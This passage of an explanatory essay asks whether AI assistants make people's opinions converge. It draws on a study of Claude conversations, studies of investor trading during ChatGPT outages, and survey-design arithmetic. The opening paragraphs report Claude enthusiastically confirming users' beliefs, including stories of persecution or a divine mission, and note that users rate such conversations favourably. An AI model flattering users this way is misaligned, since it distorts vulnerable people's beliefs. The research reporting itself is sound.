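How the distortion happens matters more for homogenisation than how often it happens. Most often, Claude enthusiastically confirmed what users already believed, including elaborate stories of persecution or a divine mission, and users then built on its answers. It rarely made things up. Confirming users' beliefs, as the mirroring assistant described earlier does, would tend to preserve or widen differences between people, even while making some people's beliefs less accurate.

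The study also found behaviour closer to reliance on a common authority. In some conversations, users repeatedly asked Claude who was right in a quarrel or whether a partner was manipulative, and accepted its verdicts with little pushback. If thousands of people describe similar quarrels and get the same verdict, they could come to judge relationships by more similar standards. Sharma and colleagues did not compare the verdicts different users received, so their results can't show whether this happens.

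Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting their beliefs, values or actions. A company that trained its assistant directly on such ratings might therefore make it mirror users more. Anthropic's preference model is a program that scores answers during training. In a test with invented prompts, choosing the answers it scored highest did little to change the rate of this behaviour. Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, risky ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kinds of people who leave ratings may also have changed.

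This study doesn't measure most of the influence that would make beliefs alike. If a million people ask how dangerous a vaccine is and all accept the same accurate answer, their beliefs converge, but every conversation gets the lowest risk rating.

It is also unclear whether experienced users become harder to influence. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which conversations with an AI made participants' views less polarised, and the effect was larger among people who used AI more often. Frequent use may make people defer to AI more, or people who are already inclined to defer may use it more often.

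### What investors did when ChatGPT stopped working

Outages avoid part of this problem because light and heavy users lose the assistant at the same moment. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) studied 21 full ChatGPT outages during US trading hours in 2023 and 2024. For each stock, it compared trading during the outage with trading at the same time of day over the previous five trading days.

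Small investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% during ChatGPT outages, so some of them were evidently using it to trade. Three measures of disagreement about individual stocks rose during the outages. These measures use unusually high trading volume as a sign of disagreement, on the assumption that people who agree on a stock's value have less reason to trade it with one another. Stock prices also moved together less. The strongest common pattern in five-minute price changes explained 17.0% of their variation across the market at normal times and 11.4% during outages.

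This result is what one would expect if ChatGPT normally makes investors' decisions more alike, and it comes closer than any other evidence here to comparing the spread of opinions with and without an assistant. But the study's data don't show what anyone asked ChatGPT or which investors used it. Prices and volumes also reflect professional traders. With only 21 outages, a few quiet days could account for some of the difference in how much stocks moved together. Outages can also only reveal ChatGPT's influence on decisions people make during them, so they miss the effect of opinions that investors adopted from it earlier and still hold.

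Researchers disagree about whether ChatGPT's shared influence makes investors less accurate. In one study of ChatGPT outages, prices tended to fall with small investors' selling and then recover when ChatGPT was available, which suggests a shared overreaction. The pattern was weaker for companies with more recent news, perhaps because ChatGPT then had more to draw on and gave more varied answers. The abstract of another outage study, posted in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025), also reports that prices varied less during outages. But it concludes that outages reduced informed trading and that AI makes prices more informative in the long run. Both studies could be right, because a shared source can make traders more accurate but less independent.

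Comparisons of trading before and after ChatGPT's release suggest a similar effect, but they are weaker evidence than the outages because many other things also changed after the release. University at Buffalo School of Management's *When AI reads the fine print, markets begin to shift* describes a study in which small investors' trades became more aligned after the release. A literature review in *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that small investors' trades came to match the AI's assessments of companies more closely, while those of short sellers, who bet on falling prices, matched them less. Some traders may therefore have begun to take the other side of small investors' trades.

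Influence may also run from investors to the assistant. A professor quoted by the Chinese University of Hong Kong's business school concludes from real users' questions that generative AI echoes the market's existing mood and has no independent influence on trading. The effects also seem to vary by community. Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues found in *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance* that AI-assisted posts were associated with better-informed trading on Seeking Alpha, a site for investment analysis, but with signs of distorted beliefs on the Reddit forum WallStreetBets. A conference version of the paper also links AI use on Seeking Alpha to less disagreement among users. AI may have reduced disagreement, or people may use it more for stocks they would have agreed about anyway.

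### The missing survey

No study appears to have measured whether the spread of opinions in a population changes with its members' use of assistants. There also seems to be no survey evidence that assistants have made opinions converge since 2023. Ordinary polls are unlikely to show whether they have, because elections, wars and prices also move opinions and the expected effect on a whole population is small.

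Suppose opinions on a policy have a standard deviation of 30 points around an average of 50%. In one month, one in 20 adults, chosen at random, discusses the policy with an assistant that answers 50%, and each moves 28% of the way to that answer, the largest weight calculated from the persuasion experiments. The standard deviation falls to 21.6 points among these people, but only to 29.6 across the whole population. Pollsters would need more than 50,000 people in each of two surveys to have a good chance of detecting the drop from 30 to 29.6. A typical poll could therefore show no change even if assistants had a strong effect on everyone who asked them.

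Researchers could survey far fewer people if they asked each person whether they had discussed the policy with an assistant. In this example, fewer than 100 people who had and fewer than 100 who had not would be enough. But people who ask an assistant may already hold less extreme opinions, so researchers would need to survey the same people before and after some of them discussed the policy with one. They would also need to include questions on topics that people rarely ask assistants about, to account for other changes between the surveys.

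Such a survey could also help distinguish between the models if researchers compared differences within groups with differences between groups. In the two-town examples, a shared answer, a predictive platform and a mirroring assistant each affected these differences in its own way. Researchers can't separate these patterns using WildChat's records, which combine everyone's topics, or stock prices, which combine everyone's trades.

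In *DeliberationBench* (2026), 4,088 Americans discussed policy questions with AI models, and their opinions shifted much as opinions had among participants in organised public deliberations. The deliberations narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, but there was no evidence that the AI conversations did. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and each participant had only one conversation. A shared assistant that people consult for years might still narrow the gap, or it might adapt to each user and leave the gap unchanged.
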